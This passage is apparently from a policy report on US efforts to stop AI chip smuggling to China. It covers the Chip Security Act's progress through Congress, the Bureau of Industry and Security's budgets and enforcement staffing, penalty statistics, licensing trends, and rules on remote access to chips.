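The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law passes to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled chips that go abroad. The department could choose remote location checks, but also "periodic on-site audits or inventories", according to the text quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems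 With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, so owners could hide the evidence before inspectors arrive. The calculations in the ChinaTalk proposal, by contrast, depend on random selection.

In July 2026 Senate negotiators planned to include the act in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to unnamed sources cited in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to this on 3 December. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said President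 Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill.

As of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the defence bill, but they had not released the final text and Congress still had to vote. In May the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports to the bureau, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. If the Chip Security Act passes in December with the committee's deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until late 2027 to impose the new requirement.

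## What Congress has paid for, and whether money is the main obstacle

Since ChinaTalk's 2023 article, Congress has given the bureau more money, though less than the Trump administration requested. Appropriators in both chambers have now written bills that would raise its budget by at least three-quarters.

### From request to enacted budget

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. The president sends Congress a nonbinding budget request. The House and Senate appropriations committees write their own bills, the two chambers agree on one text, and the president signs it. When the process runs late, as it often does, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels.

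| Fiscal year | Enacted budget | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $191 million | ChinaTalk published its article in July |
| 2024 | $191 million | Congress labelled $20 million of this as emergency money |
| 2025 | $191 million | Congress extended the 2024 budget, but the administration withheld about $20 million |
| 2026 | $235 million | The administration had requested $303 million |
| 2027 | None yet | Request and House committee bill: $450 million; Senate committee draft: $414.2 million |

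The 2025 figure is higher than what the bureau could spend, because the administration withheld the $20 million in March 2025, leaving about $171 million. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* summary describes the 2026 budget as a $44 million increase, but the budget is about $64 million more than the bureau had available in 2025.

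Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reports that House appropriators first backed the full $303 million. But the final law provided about two-fifths of the increase the administration wanted. President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

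For 2027 the House committee again matched the request. It approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would nearly double the bureau's funding while cutting the Commerce Department's total by 8.8%. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November.

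Neither bill is law. The government is running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*), which keeps the bureau's funding at about $235 million a year. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expects another stopgap until February or March. The White House wants to attach extra money for some purposes, but Trapnell names only defence, missile defence and fighting wildfires. The bureau may have to wait until spring for a large increase, even though appropriators in both chambers support one.

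### What the administration wants to buy

The 2026 request was mostly for special agents, who investigate export crimes. The administration wanted to add 193 to the existing 150 or so. Each field agent was handling about 23 cases, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. With the new agents, the same caseload would have come to about ten each.

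The administration also wanted to increase the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30. Singapore was the only posting in Southeast Asia at the time, although many known smuggling routes run through the region. Another $6 million would have paid for 19 engineers and other technical specialists.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that enforcement had $122 million and 299 positions that year, up from $86 million and 247 positions in 2024 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The bureau also had 25 enforcement officials abroad, about twice as many as before. Most of the new money therefore went to the part of the bureau that pursues smugglers.

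Kessler told the committee that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The 2027 request would slightly more than double it, to 669 positions and $301 million, and raise the number of officials abroad to 65. The largest item is nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Another $11.7 million would pay for 38 engineers and technical experts. The request also includes $20 million for investigations that support tariffs on imports, which would not help stop chip smuggling.

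These requests match ChinaTalk's general call for a larger budget more closely than they match its specific proposals. The 2026 increase had no separate item for a chip register, random inspections or new software. More officers abroad could carry out more end-use checks, but they would still lack the register they need to choose whom to visit at random.

ChinaTalk's article appears to have been one of several calls for more funding. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Congress urging it to fund the 2027 request in full, arguing that more officers and better technology were needed to counter smuggling through shell companies. The Foundation for American Innovation had already supported full funding of an earlier request, and ITI, a trade association for technology companies, also pressed for more money. Neither the April letter nor Kessler's testimony mentions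 ChinaTalk.

### Whether agents pay for themselves

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. He has put the return at 3 to 10 times an agent's annual cost, according to *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), an article by Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that advises exporters.

The 2027 request comes to about $524,000 per new agent, including support staff. The bureau puts average penalties since 2012 at more than $3.3 million per agent per year, about six times that cost and well within Lutnick's range. But penalties vary enormously around that average. The table shows total penalties in 2024 and 2025 divided by the roughly 150 agents the bureau had.

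| Period | Penalties per agent per year | Multiple of the cost of a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average since 2012 | More than $3.3 million | 6.3 |
| 2024 | $107,000 | 0.2 |
| 2025 | $2.2 million | 4.1 |

In 2024, agents brought in much less than they cost. The bureau imposed about $16 million in penalties that year, compared with $324 million in 2025.

A few cases explain most of the difference. In fiscal year 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties and $78 million of the $84 million in criminal fines, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau suspended half of the civil penalty until Cadence paid the criminal fine, so these totals also overstate what the government had collected. Another $70 million, most of that year's forfeitures, came from a man convicted over helicopter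 parts sent to the Philippines.

None of the cases listed for that year involved smuggled AI chips, though the list omits two sentencings that a court sealed. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor paid $4.25 million over power-control components and related parts sent to Huawei. Lin Chen received four months in prison and a $5,000 fine over chipmaking equipment sent to a Chinese company on the Entity List.

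The pattern continued into 2026. In the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026, the bureau imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties, about $252 million of it from the Applied Materials settlement over chipmaking equipment. When Kessler listed recent successes in July, the only one involving smuggled AI chips was the Supermicro indictment, which had not produced a fine.

To cover $152 million a year, the new agents would need to bring in an additional penalty the size of Applied Materials' about every 20 months. They might, since overworked agents have probably not pursued some large cases. But existing agents presumably pursue many of the most promising cases already, so the new agents may not match the past average. Even if they did, the fines would go to the Treasury, and Congress would still have to appropriate the bureau's budget each year.

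Lutnick's claim is thus plausible over a long period, but it is a poor argument for spending to stop chip smuggling in particular. An agent who catches a shell company before it ships a thousand chips may bring in no money and still do what ChinaTalk wanted. Penalties should also eventually fall if enforcement deters companies from breaking the rules.

### Rules before money

In December 2023 three House Republicans, Mike Gallagher, Elise Stefanik and Michael McCaul, argued that tougher rules should come before more money. Licensing decisions since then give them some support. According to the bureau's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In the last three quarters of 2025 the bureau granted 16, or about five per quarter, compared with an average of about 130 under Biden.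 The bureau praises the current administration throughout the report, but a difference this large reflects a real change of policy, and it came before Congress increased the budget.

The bureau also carried out more inspections with less money. It completed about 1,440 end-use checks in the 2024 fiscal year and 1,840 in 2025. The existing staff evidently had some room to do more.

But smugglers such as Hao Global were already breaking the rules, so stricter licensing would not have stopped them. Better rules and more investigators address different parts of the problem, so Congress had little reason to delay one for the other. House Republican appropriators have since backed the administration's full request two years in a row.

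The loophole for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which led to the bureau's May 2026 reminder, better supports the sceptics, because officials could have fixed the wording of the rules at almost no cost. However, a short-staffed agency may make more mistakes of this kind.

### Agents cannot replace experts

The bureau has also lost experienced career officials, and others now have little influence. New agents cannot easily replace them. An agent can trace a shipment, but a technical specialist has to determine whether the chip needed a licence and may have to explain that decision in court. Officials who know how earlier rules went wrong are also more likely to notice a gap in a new one.

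The administration has tried to address part of this by requesting engineers, but not in proportion to the new agents. When it prepared the 2026 request, the bureau had 33 technical specialists supporting about 150 investigators, or roughly one for every five. The request would have brought those totals to 52 and 343, or about one for every seven, although officials wrote that the 19 additional specialists would keep the ratio similar. The 2027 request is similarly unbalanced, with 38 specialists to 290 new agents.

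More money could still help if the bureau used it to recruit and keep such people. Based on the 2027 request, an engineer costs about $308,000 a year, much less than an agent. But a higher salary budget would not help experts whose superiors ignore their advice.

### Policing and guidance

Exporters object that the money would pay for punishment rather than help them follow the rules. Sheppard Mullin points out that the 2027 request contains nothing to reduce the backlog of licence applications or improve guidance. The firm also cites reports that the bureau told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. A company that cannot get a clear answer may break a rule by mistake or lose a legitimate sale.

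The bureau's figures look better than this complaint suggests. In 2025, despite a 43-day government shutdown, it processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, compared with 60 the year before. Its exporter services office answered 35,516 calls and emails in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 5,000 more than the year before. However, the average covers only processed applications, so it leaves out any that officials have put on hold, which are the ones exporters complain about most.

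Agents also do some of the advising. Dunlap, a former senior agent, expected that a larger budget would mean more visits to chip and aerospace companies to explain the rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). These visits may help exporters recognise suspicious buyers, but they won't speed up licence applications. That is a good reason to fund licensing too, but it doesn't much weaken ChinaTalk's argument.

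### Chips that China can use legally

The most serious objection is that China gets much of its access to American chips without smuggling. In its April 2026 article, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Even if the bureau had stopped all smuggling, Chinese companies would still have had that remote access.

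The government can also choose to allow more chip sales to China. In January 2026 it moved to case-by-case review, which made it possible to license exports of the H200, a more capable successor to the H100. Lutnick told senators in April that none had yet been sold to China. If the bureau approves such sales, inspectors can check that the chips stay with the declared buyer, but they cannot reverse the approval.

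A government rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed the remote-access gap. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. More inspectors alone could not have achieved this, because it required a change in the law.

Yet the new rule also strengthens the case for funding. To enforce it, officials will have to find out who is renting chips in foreign data centres, including customers hidden behind shell companies. Checking that the chips are in place may not reveal who is using them, so the bureau will need staff who can read cloud companies' customer records and trace the owners. For now, it will have to do this work on its 2026 budget.
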